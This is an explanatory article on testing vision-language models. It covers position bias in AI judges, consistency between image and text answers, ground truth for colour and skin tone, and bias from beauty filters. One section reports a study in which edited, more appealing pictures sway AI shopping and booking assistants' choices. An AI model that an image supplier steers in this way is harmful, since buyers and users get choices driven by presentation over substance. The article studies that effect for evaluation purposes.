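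When the researchers added a false claim to the prompt that 90% of human evaluators preferred the edit people had actually rejected, all five judges' agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 percentage points. A tester who wants a neutral paraphrase has to leave out anything that hints at an answer.

The audit's stability measure counts a verdict as stable if A becomes B, B becomes A, or a tie remains a tie, so a judge that always answered "Tie" would be perfectly stable. Huang and colleagues do not define a "reversal", but the term seems to exclude changes between a winner and a tie. The stability of qwen3.5-plus was 35.2%, so 64.8% of its verdicts changed, about four percentage points more than the reported reversal rate.

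Counting ties as stable probably affects the ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first with 89.9% stability, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 84.6%. But Gemini named the same winner in both orders on only 76.7% of pairs, compared with 80.8% for GPT-5.5 and 79.4% for Kimi K2.5. These percentages may come from the smaller set of 438 pairs where people had a clear preference, so they may not be directly comparable with the stability scores. Even so, many of Gemini's stable verdicts must have been ties. Testers should report stable winners and stable ties separately, because a tie is a good answer when two edits are equally good but not when people clearly preferred one.

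### Keeping only the answers that agree

The simplest remedy is to ask in both orders and keep a verdict only if the same image wins both times. Huang and colleagues measured how many pairs this leaves undecided. In the table, "decided" is the share of pairs with a winner, and "accuracy" is how often the verdicts on those pairs agree with people's.

| Judge | One order: decided | One order: accuracy | Both orders agree: decided | Both orders agree: accuracy |
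|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 88.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7% | 87.8% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o with a scoring guide | 94.3% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 82.7% |
| qwen3.5-plus | 98.1% | 49.9% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

Accuracy rises for four of the judges, but only because the rule discards pairs. Out of 100 pairs, Kimi K2.5 goes from about 86 right and 12 wrong to 74 right and 6 wrong, which means roughly two thirds of its discarded verdicts were correct. For GPT-4o, only about half were correct, so the rule mostly removed guesses.

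For qwen3.5-plus, the verdicts that stayed the same were wrong nearly two thirds of the time. That accuracy is too far below 50% to be chance, which suggests that something in the task or the format caused the errors, perhaps by leading the model to mix up the pictures.

A more lenient rule also accepts a winner when one image order gives a winner and the other gives a tie. With Gemini, this rule decided 85.2% of pairs with 89.3% accuracy, both higher than when asking once.

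Requiring a model to pick the same image in every order discards more prompts when there are more images. *When the Judge Acts* applied this requirement to the Qwen model and kept only 46% of prompts. On those, the model's advantage over a random choice was 0.123, compared with 0.047 over all prompts.

### Changing the answer format

A fixed format makes replies easier to read but doesn't remove position bias. In the same study, the bias remained when the prompt asked only for a choice, without a full ranking. Replacing the labels A to D with arbitrary two-character codes seems to have made it worse, as the model then picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with 44.8% in the choice-only version. The letter A therefore can't be the only cause of the bias.

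Telling the model what to look for may help more. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* had models judge by a written list of criteria they had generated beforehand from examples. With the list, GPT-5's accuracy gap between the two orders narrowed from 32.6 to 28.2 points. Adding examples of human preferences with reasons to the prompt narrowed the gap to 9.3 points and raised average accuracy from 72.4% to 88.8%, a gain large enough to need independent confirmation. The benefit would probably be smaller for a question as simple as which jacket is darker, because there are few criteria to list.

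### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging uses both answers instead of discarding pairs. *Molmo’s Favourite Image*, a blog post about the small open model Molmo 7B-D, explains how this cancels a constant bias. Let d be the amount by which the model's score favours the black jacket, and b the extra score it gives to whatever is on the left. The score for "left" minus the score for "right" is then

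- b + d with the black jacket on the left
- b − d with the black jacket on the right

Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result leaves d.

If b is 1.0 and d is 0.4, the differences are 1.4 and 0.6. At a temperature of 1, the model gives "left" a probability of 80% in one order and 65% in the other, so "left" is the more likely answer both times. Averaging the two orders gives the black jacket a probability of 60%. A rule that keeps only pairs where the model picks the same jacket in both orders would have discarded this pair.

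Averaging over the two image orders reveals a weak preference that the bias was hiding, but doesn't strengthen it, because both orders contain the same two photographs. If the vision encoder loses the difference in shade, the preference d is zero and the average is a tie. If the model mistakes the charcoal jacket for the darker one, d is negative, and averaging makes the model name the wrong jacket more consistently.

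The method also assumes that the bias is the same in both orders. If the model gives the black jacket an extra 1.0 when it is on the left but gives the charcoal one an extra 2.0 there, perhaps because of a conspicuous logo, half of the difference remains. The result is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which favours the wrong jacket.

Averaging over both orders takes twice as many requests and works best with the model's scores. Without them, the tester has to repeat each order many times at a temperature above zero and average the shares of answers. The number of orders grows quickly with more options, reaching 24 for four images. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of audio models, notes that earlier work on multiple-choice questions averaged over either every order or only rotations of the options, which would take four requests for four images.

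Some pairs remain too close to call even after averaging. In the blog post, Molmo compared 64 generated paintings in pairs, in both orders, and its preferences contained many cycles. All of them disappeared when the author ignored preferences weaker than about 52% to 48%, which removed roughly a fifth of the comparisons. A similar cut-off for the jackets would let the system answer "too close to call" for preferences below it. The tester would have to set the cut-off using pairs with known answers, since the strength of a preference doesn't always indicate whether it is correct.

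## Agreement between answers from images and answers from text

If a model picks the black jacket as the darker of two in photographs, it should pick the same jacket from a text description of both. When the answers differ, the model may handle images and text differently, or the description may omit something the photographs show. This possible omission makes cross-modal consistency harder to test for appearance than for written material.

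### A conversion that keeps the right answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. Let d be the content, q the question and M(d, q) the model's answer. Let K be a conversion, for example from image to text, that keeps everything needed to answer q, so that the right answer stays the same. The model is consistent if, for every item and question,

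M(d, q) = M(K(d), q)

The consistency score is the share of items on which the two answers match.

An equation is easy to convert in this way. A photograph of "2x + 4 = 14" contains the same information as the typed equation, and x is 5 in both.

Text can't fully replace a photograph of a jacket. "A black wool jacket with brass buttons" leaves out the weave, the fading at the elbows and the exact shade. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that conversion can lose fine visual detail, and they chose tasks that avoid the problem. But the conversion K only has to keep what one question requires. The words "black" and "charcoal grey" are enough to answer "Which is darker?", though a short description probably isn't enough to answer "Which looks more worn?" A description can also give away the answer by saying that one jacket is darker than the other, so that the model doesn't have to compare them.

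Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4V on at most 50 items per task. It added up the numbers correctly in 93% of tables given as text but only 3% of the same tables given as images, although it could transcribe every image correctly. Its consistency between the two formats was 0.10, the highest possible given those accuracies.

The highest score, 0.92, was for mathematical reasoning, where GPT-4V was right on 40% of problems from text and 36% from images. It was right both times on at most 36% of problems, so for 92% of the answers to match, it must have given the same wrong answer on at least 56%. That seems high, so the score may have counted any two wrong answers as a match.

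### The same question as text, image and both

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tests more recent models on a new benchmark, REST, which presents each question as text, as a picture of that text, and as a mixture of the two. The questions come from three existing tests (exam questions, school science and arithmetic word problems) and from 150 new sets of equations that no model could have seen in training. A model is consistent on a question if it gives the same answer in all three forms.

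| Model | Same answer in all three forms | Right in some forms but not all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% |

The last column is a share of the questions the model got right in at least one form. Most of the 15 models did best with text. On the exam questions, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 84% from text and 77% from images.

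To control for reading errors, van Sprang and colleagues also asked each model to transcribe the picture. The table includes only questions for which the model transcribed every letter and digit correctly. Including the other questions changed the consistency scores by less than two points for every model, so misreading explains little of the inconsistency.

Ordinary unreliability may explain more of the disagreement. On the equations, GPT-4o-mini scored between 61% and 65% in each of the three forms but gave the same answer in all three only 39% of the time. It probably makes mistakes in long calculations, and these could differ between any two prompts. REST doesn't repeat identical prompts or reword the text versions, so it doesn't measure how many answers would change without a switch from text to image.

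Unreadable replies are another possible cause, because REST counts them as wrong. On the science questions, Phi-4 scored 60% from text, 35% from images and 49% from a mixture of the two. It answered about 11% of questions correctly in all three forms, close to the 10% expected if its successes in each form were independent. The overlap should be larger, since a question that is hard in one form is usually hard in the others. Random formatting failures would produce this pattern, so Phi-4's score may be weak evidence of how it handles images.

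### Resolution and colour of the text

REST+ shows 1,085 of the exam questions in ten ways, varying the font, resolution and colour. Most models scored lower on REST+ than on REST, partly because eleven answers have to match instead of three.

Lower resolution made some models much less consistent. When it fell from 200 to 50 dots per inch, Claude Haiku 4.5's consistency dropped from 76% to 54%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's stayed at about 71%. These figures include misread questions, and the share of questions that Claude transcribed perfectly fell from 94% to 57%, so much of its drop probably comes from reading errors. The image the model receives may no longer contain the detail needed to read the text, as with the fine stripes on a jacket.

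The font made little difference, but most models did better with coloured text, especially red or yellow, than with black. The result for yellow is surprising because people find yellow text on white hard to read. Each colour appeared on only about 180 questions, so gains of a few points could be due to chance.

### Finding similarities between two scenes

CAST comes closer to comparing jackets because it uses pairs of photographs. Dagan, Loginova and Batra (2025), in *CAST*, took 100 pairs of fairly similar photographs, each with a detailed description written by a person. The test has two steps:

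1. The model lists similarities between the two scenes, using the photographs, the descriptions or both.
2. The same model judges whether each of its statements is true, again using the photographs, the descriptions or both.

The score is the share of statements that the model accepts, averaged over three wordings of the question. The table gives results for four of the nine models.

| Model | Written and judged from descriptions | Written from descriptions, judged from photographs | Written and judged from photographs | Written from photographs, judged from descriptions |
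|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 73% | 90% | 79% |
| MiniCPM V2 | 92% | 90% | 91% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 91% | 87% | 91% | 68% |
| InternVL2 | 67% | 66% | 78% | 57% |

Seven of the nine models scored lowest on statements written from photographs and judged from descriptions. Rejecting some of these statements is reasonable. For example, a model may see in the photographs that both bathtubs have a drain cover, but it can't confirm this from descriptions that don't mention drain covers. An option such as "the description does not say" would separate missing information from contradiction.

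Models also reject statements that they wrote from the same input. In an example from the preprint of *CAST* (Dagan, Loginova and Batra, 2024), one photograph shows a grey tabby and the other a black and white cat. Given both the photographs and their descriptions, the model wrote that both cats were black and white. It later accepted this statement when given only the photographs, but rejected it when given only the descriptions or both together. The original mistake did not come from switching between images and text, so the scores for writing and judging from the same input are the right baseline for the scores for writing from one input and judging from another.

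Dagan and colleagues point out that a model that answers "true" to every statement would get a perfect score. MiniCPM's 90% in the second column could therefore reflect either good agreement or a tendency to answer "true" when given photographs. Adding statements from unrelated pairs would distinguish the two, because most of those statements should be false.

### How a photograph changes a description

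If a model's descriptions depend on irrelevant features of a photograph, comparisons of those descriptions will be unreliable. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions*, tested this with 30 breeds of cat and dog and eight kinds of food. They asked seven models for adjectives that describe a breed or food in general. In one version of the prompt, they named the breed or food ("the cat breed British Shorthair"), and in the other they showed a photograph and wrote "this cat breed". They used only photographs whose subject every model had identified correctly.

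When a photograph replaced the name, the share of physical terms among the most frequent adjectives for animals rose from 16.7% to 32.8% on average. For food, the share of sensory terms, such as those for taste and texture, fell from 83.6% to 73.2%. The shift for food was fairly consistent across models, but two models didn't show the shift for animals. Qwen2.5-VL-32B hardly changed, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite mostly used fewer physical terms with photographs. Part of the effect could come from removing the name rather than adding the photograph. A third version with both would separate the two.

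The adjectives also varied with the framing of the photograph. Wang and colleagues compared images in which the animal or food dominates with images that show it in a wider setting, such as a dog playing or a dish on a crowded table. The adjectives differed significantly in 87 of 210 combinations of model and breed, compared with about ten expected by chance. For food, they differed in 40 of 56. The higher rate for food may partly reflect the larger sample, because each food had 30 photographs per framing and each breed had only eight. Adjectives often differed about as much between two photographs with the same framing as between two with different framings, so framing is only one source of variation.

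For the jackets, a model might write "charcoal, woollen, single-breasted" from a plain product photograph and "casual, warm, stylish" from a street photograph. The second description doesn't help decide which jacket is darker. Wang and colleagues suggest identifying the subject first and then asking about it in text alone. That works for a breed, whose general properties are common knowledge, but not for the shade of a particular jacket.

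### Putting the picture into words first

Describing an image before answering sometimes helps a lot. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V describe each table first, its accuracy rose from 3% to 93% and its consistency with the text version rose from 0.10 to 0.90. On logic questions, accuracy rose from 44% to 56%. However, in the ordinary condition they had told the model to answer without reasoning, so some of the gain may come from writing anything at all before answering.

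The models in REST reasoned step by step in every condition, and transcribing first did not consistently help them. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on the equations by 10 points but lowered a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on the exam questions by 13. For questions about appearance, a written description can leave out the detail needed to answer. In the test by Kil and colleagues, GPT-4V did worse on distance when it compared its own written estimates.

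### A test with the two jackets

A tester can find out where a comparison goes wrong by asking "Which is darker?" in three ways:

1. Show the model both photographs.
2. Show it each photograph in a separate conversation and ask for a description. Then supply the two descriptions in a new conversation, without the photographs.
3. Supply measured values in text, such as "The left jacket reflects 5% of the light and the right jacket reflects 10%."

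Each version should offer "cannot tell" as an answer, and the tester should run all three in both orders with several repeats.

The measured values have to fit the question. Answering a question about the cloth requires its reflectance, while average pixel values only show how the jackets look in the photographs.

The wording of the request for a description also matters. "Describe this jacket" elicits whatever the model happens to mention, while "Describe how dark the cloth of this jacket is" is more likely to elicit the detail needed for the comparison. If both descriptions say "dark grey", the right answer in the second step is "cannot tell", and the tester should not count it as a contradiction.

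| From photographs | From its own descriptions | From measured values | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Cannot tell | Right | The descriptions left out the difference |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model detects each shade but compares the images badly |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model misjudges at least one shade |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model may misunderstand the question |

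These patterns are evidence only when they recur over many pairs, because a guess can produce any of them once. If the model answers correctly from descriptions written by a person, that would help to confirm the first explanation, that its own descriptions were at fault.

Comparing 5% with 10% is so easy that most models should always get it right. Agreement between the first and third versions then equals the model's accuracy on the photographs, so the third version is mainly a check that the model understands the question.

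A model may also fill gaps in a text description with assumptions. If the prompt says only that one jacket is leather and the other is denim, the model may call the leather one darker because leather jackets are often black, even if this one is pale tan.

### Seeing one colour and naming another

Such assumptions can also override what a photograph shows. In the experiment with blue bananas and other oddly coloured objects, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues examined whether models that answered "yellow" had failed to detect the blue or had detected it but answered from prior knowledge. They conclude that the models had the colour information but failed to act on it.

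Part of the evidence is correlational. A tenth of the way through a model's layers, a simple classifier could already identify the picture's colour from the model's internal state, and it did so about equally well whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. This shows that the information is present, but not that the later layers can use it. Across seven models, success also correlated strongly (0.85) with how far the picture's colour outscored the usual colour in the final scores. This correlation is little evidence of the cause, because success meant that the picture's colour had the higher final score.

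The researchers also recorded a model's internal state while it processed a picture of a yellow banana, then inserted that state while the model processed the blue one. This changed 60 to 84% of answers from the picture's colour to the usual colour. Replacing only the image parts of the state produced most of this effect in every model tested, while replacing only the text parts produced almost none.

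The intervention is good evidence that the image parts carry the colour the model reports, but weak evidence that prior knowledge overrides them. The inserted state came from a picture of a yellow banana, so a model that relied entirely on the image would also switch to "yellow".

In a second intervention, the researchers tried to correct the errors by pushing the models' internal state in the direction that separates oddly coloured objects from normal ones. At the best layer, this raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models. It worked better in early layers than in the later ones, where the picture's colour overtakes the object's usual colour. This could mean that the colour signal needed strengthening, which would fit poorly with the claim that models already see well enough.

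Prior knowledge probably causes fewer errors with jackets, but it could still cause some with jeans, school uniforms or a football shirt in an unfamiliar colour.

### Where answers from two kinds of input separate

Van Sprang and colleagues looked for a more general cause of disagreement. They gave open models photographs of objects and the matching words, and measured how often a model's internal representation of a photograph was closer to its representation of the matching word than to that of any other word. Models that matched photographs to words more often also tended to be more consistent on REST. This is a correlation across a small number of models, and a better model might do well on both for unrelated reasons. The researchers suggest training a model to make its image and word representations more alike and checking whether its consistency improves.

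Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, did intervene, though they compared images with sound, not with text. They gave three models the same multiple-choice questions with the evidence as a picture or a recording, and examined the internal state just before each answer. This state is a long list of numbers. A subspace is a small set of directions in which the list can vary, and Cho and Park found two subspaces of interest:

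- Three directions identify which answer the model is about to give.
- Two other directions help to predict whether its answers from the picture and the recording will differ.

The signals that predict disagreement are only correlated with it, and fairly weakly. A classifier given all the information outside the answer directions predicted disagreement correctly 64 to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cho and Park acknowledge that it may partly detect which questions are hard. When they pushed the state along the two predictive directions, the answers changed no more than when they pushed it in a random direction.

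On questions where the picture and the recording had led to the same answer, pushing along the answer directions for only one of them made the answers differ in 77 to 100% of cases, compared with 5 to 25% when the same push was applied to both. This shows that a shift in the answer state is enough to cause disagreement, which is expected because the researchers chose those directions for identifying the answer. It doesn't show what causes the shift when nobody intervenes.

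A similar intervention could help explain disagreements about the jackets. When a model answers correctly from measured values but incorrectly from photographs, a researcher could copy parts of its internal state from the first case into the second, one layer at a time. The measured values would have to be close to those in the photographs, and the jackets would have to be on the same sides in both cases. The earliest layer at which copying corrects the answer would suggest where the model loses the difference in shade, unless copying from an unrelated pair with the same correct answer worked equally well.

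## What counts as the right answer in ordinary photographs

A rendering program stores the reflectance of every surface, so a tester can look up which of two jackets is darker. Ordinary photographs come without such a record, and the tester usually can't get the jackets to measure them. A second photograph of the same jackets rarely isolates one change, because the light, angle, focus and camera may all differ.

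Testers usually ask people to label the pictures, but those people work only from the same pictures as the model. If sunlight makes a black jacket look lighter than a charcoal one, both the people and the model may pick the charcoal jacket as the darker one, and the tester will score the model's mistake as correct.

### Measurement, agreement and self-report

A tester can measure the object, ask several people to judge the picture, or ask the person in it. These standards support different claims.

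| Standard | What it can validate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | Answers about the surface | How the surface looks to people in one picture |
| Agreement among people | Answers about how things look, or what most viewers prefer | An error that the picture causes in everyone |
| The subject's own report | How people describe themselves, and facts the picture doesn't show | What an instrument would read or a stranger would see |

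Measurement is easier than it sounds. Wu, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Measured Albedo in the Wild*, measured 434 surfaces in 46 indoor scenes with a camera, a tripod and a grey card that reflects 18% of the light. They photographed each surface twice from the same position, once with the card lying on it and once without. The card and the surface receive the same light, so

surface reflectance = card reflectance × (surface brightness / card brightness)

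Suppose the black jacket reads 250 in the sun, where the card reads 900. The jacket's reflectance is 0.18 × 250/900 = 5%. The charcoal jacket reads only 125 in the shade, but the card reads 225 there, so the charcoal jacket's reflectance is 10%. The readings have to come from the camera's raw file, because the values in ordinary image files don't rise in proportion to the light. The method also needs a flat, even patch of cloth that isn't very shiny.

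Programs that estimate reflectance can come to agree more with people while agreeing less with measurements. For years, researchers tested these programs on a collection of indoor photographs in which at least five crowdworkers had judged, for each pair of points, which surface was darker or whether the two were equal. Wu and colleagues found that programs that scored better on this test often recovered the brightness, colour or texture of surfaces less well. When they trained three programs further on both the measurements and the crowd's judgements, the errors in brightness, colour and texture fell by 36%, 18% and 8% on average, while the score against the crowd got 2% worse.

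This is partly because the crowd's labels record only which surface is darker, not by how much. The missing information matters less for the jackets, because the question is only about their order. The more serious risk there is that a photograph misleads everyone.

### Skin tone by instrument, by eye and by self-report

The standards can diverge widely for skin tone, where two scales are common. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and began as a medical guide to how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The Monk scale has ten reference colours and describes how skin looks.

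Instruments give the most consistent readings. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, three readings of the same skin with a colorimeter, a device that measures colour under its own light, had a reliability of 0.98 out of 1. Two people who rated patients in person on the Monk scale reached a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.75. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, and consistent readings can still be inaccurate.

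Photographs lose much of the information about skin lightness that a colorimeter records. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) compared colorimeter readings of the lightness of people's faces with values a program computed from photographs. The colorimeter readings formed separate peaks for participants who identified as Black and those who identified as White, while the two groups' values from photographs overlapped heavily.

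People's ratings of their own skin colour are only a rough guide to its measured lightness. *Validity of a Self-Assessment Skin Tone Palette Compared to a Colorimeter* cites a study of students in which the two correlated at −0.70, so self-ratings accounted for about half of the variation in lightness. It also cites a ten-point scale whose reliability was only 0.59 when the same women answered twice.

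Self-reports also don't match what strangers see. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, three annotators rated 810 facial images of 90 hospital patients. Each annotator was consistent, but agreement between them was moderate to low. They often gave lighter ratings than the patients' own when patients described themselves as dark, and darker ratings when patients described themselves as light. Noise alone would produce some of this pattern, because when a self-rating is near the end of the scale, a different rating will usually be closer to the middle.

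Skin can also change colour, unlike the cloth of a jacket. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* explains that skin colour comes mainly from melanin and haemoglobin, so a tan or a flush changes the skin itself. A skin colour measurement taken in winter may therefore be wrong for a photograph taken in August.

### Why one person can have two correct labels

In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) distinguishes a person's true skin tone from the apparent tone in one picture. In one example, strong red light covers most of a woman's visible skin, but a small dim area in the middle of her face suggests that her skin is pale. The correct answer is therefore "reddish" if the question is about her apparent tone and "pale" if it is about her true tone.

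Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) note in *Skin Tone in the Wild* that a person at step 10 of the Monk scale may look like step 3 in intense light. A model that answers "3" would then be correct about how the skin looks in the picture but seven steps off the person's actual skin tone, so the right answer depends on which of the two the question asks for.

Some automatic methods can report only the apparent tone. One common formula combines the lightness L of the skin pixels, from 0 to 100, with b, which measures how yellow they are:

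angle = arctan((L − 50) / b)

A higher angle means lighter skin. With L = 60 and b = 20, the angle is 27°. If brighter light raises L to 70 and b stays the same, the angle becomes 45°, even though the person's skin hasn't changed.

Human annotators also need to know which question they are answering. In a pilot for *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), photographers judged the visible skin and allowed for the lighting, while dermatologists were more likely to estimate the tone of skin hidden under clothing. Both readings of "skin tone" are reasonable, but they produce different labels.

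### How much annotators disagree

Matias and colleagues collected 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people from public datasets and gave each person one label on the ten-step Monk skin tone scale. One annotator labelled everyone, and two others independently labelled 1,000 of the same people. On average, two annotators chose the same step for 38.8% of people and came within one step for 88%. Random labels would match 10% of the time and come within one step about 28%.

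Matias and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.935, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This makes agreement look somewhat better than it is, because the 1,000 people included 100 from each tone, and alpha rises when a sample contains many people who are easy to tell apart. In a sample of only people with tones 4 to 6, the same one-step disagreements would give a much lower alpha.

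Schumann and colleagues tested whether annotators could judge skin tone despite differences in lighting. They photographed 19 people in varied poses and light, taking all the pictures of each person within four hours so that the person's skin had no time to tan or fade. Annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines labeled the 1,515 pictures, with 25 labels per picture. For 18 of the 19 people, the median label was within one step of the label approved by Ellis Monk, who created the skin tone scale. The average distance was 0.78 steps in both good and poor light.

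So people can allow for lighting fairly well, at least after training and when the tester combines many labels. But the labels also varied with the annotators' region, which a large panel from one country would not reveal. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators instead of the usual three for difficult pictures, with two from each of five regions.

### How well models label skin tone

Matias and colleagues used their labels to train SkinToneNet, a specialised network rather than a vision-language model. Its results still show how hard the task is.

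| Test photographs | Exact label | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| New people from *Skin Tone in the Wild* | 43% | 87% |
| Photographs by Schumann and colleagues | 40% | 86% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26% | 71% |
| FACET | 27% | 70% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 28% |

The first row looks like human agreement, but the network was trained and tested on the main annotator's labels, so it may have learned that person's habits as well as the skill. The lower scores on Casual Conversations and FACET could come from harder photographs, from annotators who use the scale differently, or both.

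Lu tested general-purpose models on six skin-tone categories from "dark" to "pale". Six annotators labelled each picture, and it entered the dataset only if at least four agreed. With finer scales, including the Monk scale, annotators reached a valid consensus on fewer than 30% of pictures.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43.1% |
| Phi-3.5 | 41.4% |
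| LLaVA-NeXT | 40.5% |
| Pixel formula | 24.8% |
| Network trained on the dataset | 74.2% |

The pixel formula did little better than always answering "dark", which would be right on 23% of the dataset. This is unsurprising, because the formula measures apparent tone rather than the true tone that the labels describe.

The five multimodal models leaned towards lighter tones overall, although they also called many brown-skinned people dark. Lu's scoring probably exaggerates some of their errors. The prompt asked for one word, and Lu counted an answer as "medium" only if it was "beige", "yellow", "blond" or "blonde", so a model may have called medium skin "light" for lack of a better word. The scoring can't explain all the errors, because accuracy was slightly lower when Lu had the models choose from the six labels.

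The larger difficulty is that an image generator made 5,509 of the 7,299 pictures. A generated person has no skin to measure and can't report a skin tone, so the label is only what the annotators inferred. Accuracy on these pictures measures how well a model agrees with the annotators, not whether it recovers real skin tone.

### Judgements with no physical answer

No instrument can measure which of two people is more attractive or which product looks better, so the only standard is agreement among people, who may not agree. If 60% of people prefer picture A to picture B, two random people will agree only 52% of the time. A panel of five will favor B by majority about 32% of the time, so a label based on the panel's vote is unreliable. For such pairs, it is better to compare the share of people who choose A with the share of the model's answers that choose A.

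Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, tested whether attractiveness changes a model's answers to other questions. They used portraits of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter. Human raters found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. Seven open models then answered 91 two-choice questions about each portrait, such as whether the person was "confident" or "insecure". The study used three random seeds and four versions of each question, which were designed to cancel any preference for one option.

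The filter made a statistically significant difference on 83.8% of the questions, averaged over the models. On the 33 questions that set a good trait against a bad one, the figure was 92.6%, and nearly every difference favoured the filtered face. (The abstract that Gulati and colleagues published gives 86.2% and 94.8%, but the results for the individual models average to the lower figures.)

These percentages don't show how large the differences were. The table gives one model's answers to four of the questions.

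| Choice | Picks the first word, no filter | Picks the first word, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy or untrustworthy | 48% | 79% |
| Confident or insecure | 39% | 69% |
| Calm or agitated | 72% | 78% |
| Peaceful or controversial | 61% | 63% |

All four differences count as significant, but one is 31 percentage points and another is 2. In all seven models, the effect was stronger for photographs of women.

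Attractiveness may not be the only cause. Gulati and colleagues mention earlier findings that beauty filters also make people look younger and make faces from different racial groups look more alike. A filter that only smooths the skin, or a set of portraits matched for apparent age, would help separate these effects.

### Edits that make a picture more persuasive

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) studied choices that shopping and booking assistants might make. Nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose between pictures of products, houses, hotels or job candidates. An image editor, instructed to keep the main subject the same, had made some of the pictures more appealing by changing the lighting, composition or background.

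One round of editing raised the probability that a model would choose a picture by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 over the original. Further rounds, guided by a judge model's criticism of each version, often added another 0.1 to 0.3. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a simple preference for one position can't explain the gains.

People's choices shifted in the same direction as the models'. In an experiment with 154 participants, people chose original pictures about 30% of the time, pictures with one round of editing 56 to 62% of the time, and final versions 62 to 68% of the time. If a tester took human choices as the standard, much of the models' shift would count as correct.

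Whether it should count depends on the question and on what the edit changed.

| Question | Change to the picture | Should the answer be able to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Which photograph looks better? | Warmer light | Yes, because the question is about the photograph |
| Which jacket is better made? | Warmer light | No |
| Which jacket is better made? | A torn seam comes into view | Yes, because the picture contains new evidence |
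| Who is more trustworthy? | A beauty filter | No, and "cannot tell" is the best answer |
| Which hotel room is more comfortable? | Better furniture | Yes, if the room really has that furniture |

Cherep and colleagues' edits fall into several of these rows. Some houses gained a twilight sky, which doesn't change the building, while others gained lush landscaping, which a buyer might reasonably pay for. Hotel rooms got more luxurious furniture, and job candidates got business clothes. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the line between presentation and substance is sometimes fuzzy, and that some changes could make an item a better choice. Their figures are therefore good evidence that editing pictures changes models' choices, but they overstate how often the change is a mistake. If the furniture is invented, the model's choice may be reasonable given the picture, and whoever supplied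 the picture is at fault.

Cherep and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by using an image editor to make the irrelevant features of the two pictures more alike before the models chose. Three passes of editing brought the choices closer to an even split but did not remove the effect, and the models' answers then depended more often on the order of the pictures.

### How the choice of photographs changes the score

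The mix of easy and close pairs can change a consistency score more than the alteration does. Suppose a model's answers follow the S-shaped curve used earlier, with no bias and a slope of 0.5. Two runs of the same question would agree 99% of the time for jackets 10 lightness points apart (an easy pair) and 61% of the time for jackets 2 points apart (a close pair). The model's consistency would be 91% on a test with 80% easy pairs and 68% on a test with 80% close pairs, even if the alteration had no effect.

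Removing disputed cases, as in Lu's dataset and MLLM-CompBench, has the same effect as adding easy pairs. A tester can instead keep those cases, report them separately, and accept "too close to call" as an answer.

Public photographs carry another risk, because they may be in a model's training data, which can make test results misleading. Matias and colleagues found that SkinToneNet's accuracy, averaged equally over the ten tones, was 90.5% when photographs of the same people appeared in both training and test sets. The same network scored 35.6% on people absent from its training data. It had apparently learned to recognise the individuals or their backgrounds. A vision-language model trained on a photograph without its skin-tone label would gain less, but it might still have learned a celebrity's usual appearance or the colour of a well-known product.

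A result for one category may not hold for another. Cherep and colleagues condensed the most successful edits into short instructions and applied them in one step. For hotels and houses, the condensed instructions brought choices closer to those for the fully edited pictures, and for job candidates they worked slightly better than the full process. For products, they did worse than simply asking the editor for a more appealing picture, perhaps because the edits that improve a picture of a lamp don't improve one of a shoe. A model's consistency on jackets is likewise weak evidence about its consistency on sofas or faces.

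### Testing a model for one particular use

Suppose a second-hand clothing site wants a model to tell buyers which of two garments is darker, using photographs that sellers take at home. The most relevant test would use photographs like these, with several of each garment:

1. Decide that the question is about the cloth, and write the prompt accordingly.
2. Choose garments at random from those people actually sell. Add some close pairs, but report their results separately.
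3. Measure each garment with a grey card.
4. Have several sellers photograph each garment at home with their own phones, without special instructions. Keep the pictures off the web.
5. Ask about ten people to compare the photographs, and other people to compare the garments side by side.
6. Run the model on the same pairs of photographs, in both orders and with identical repeats.

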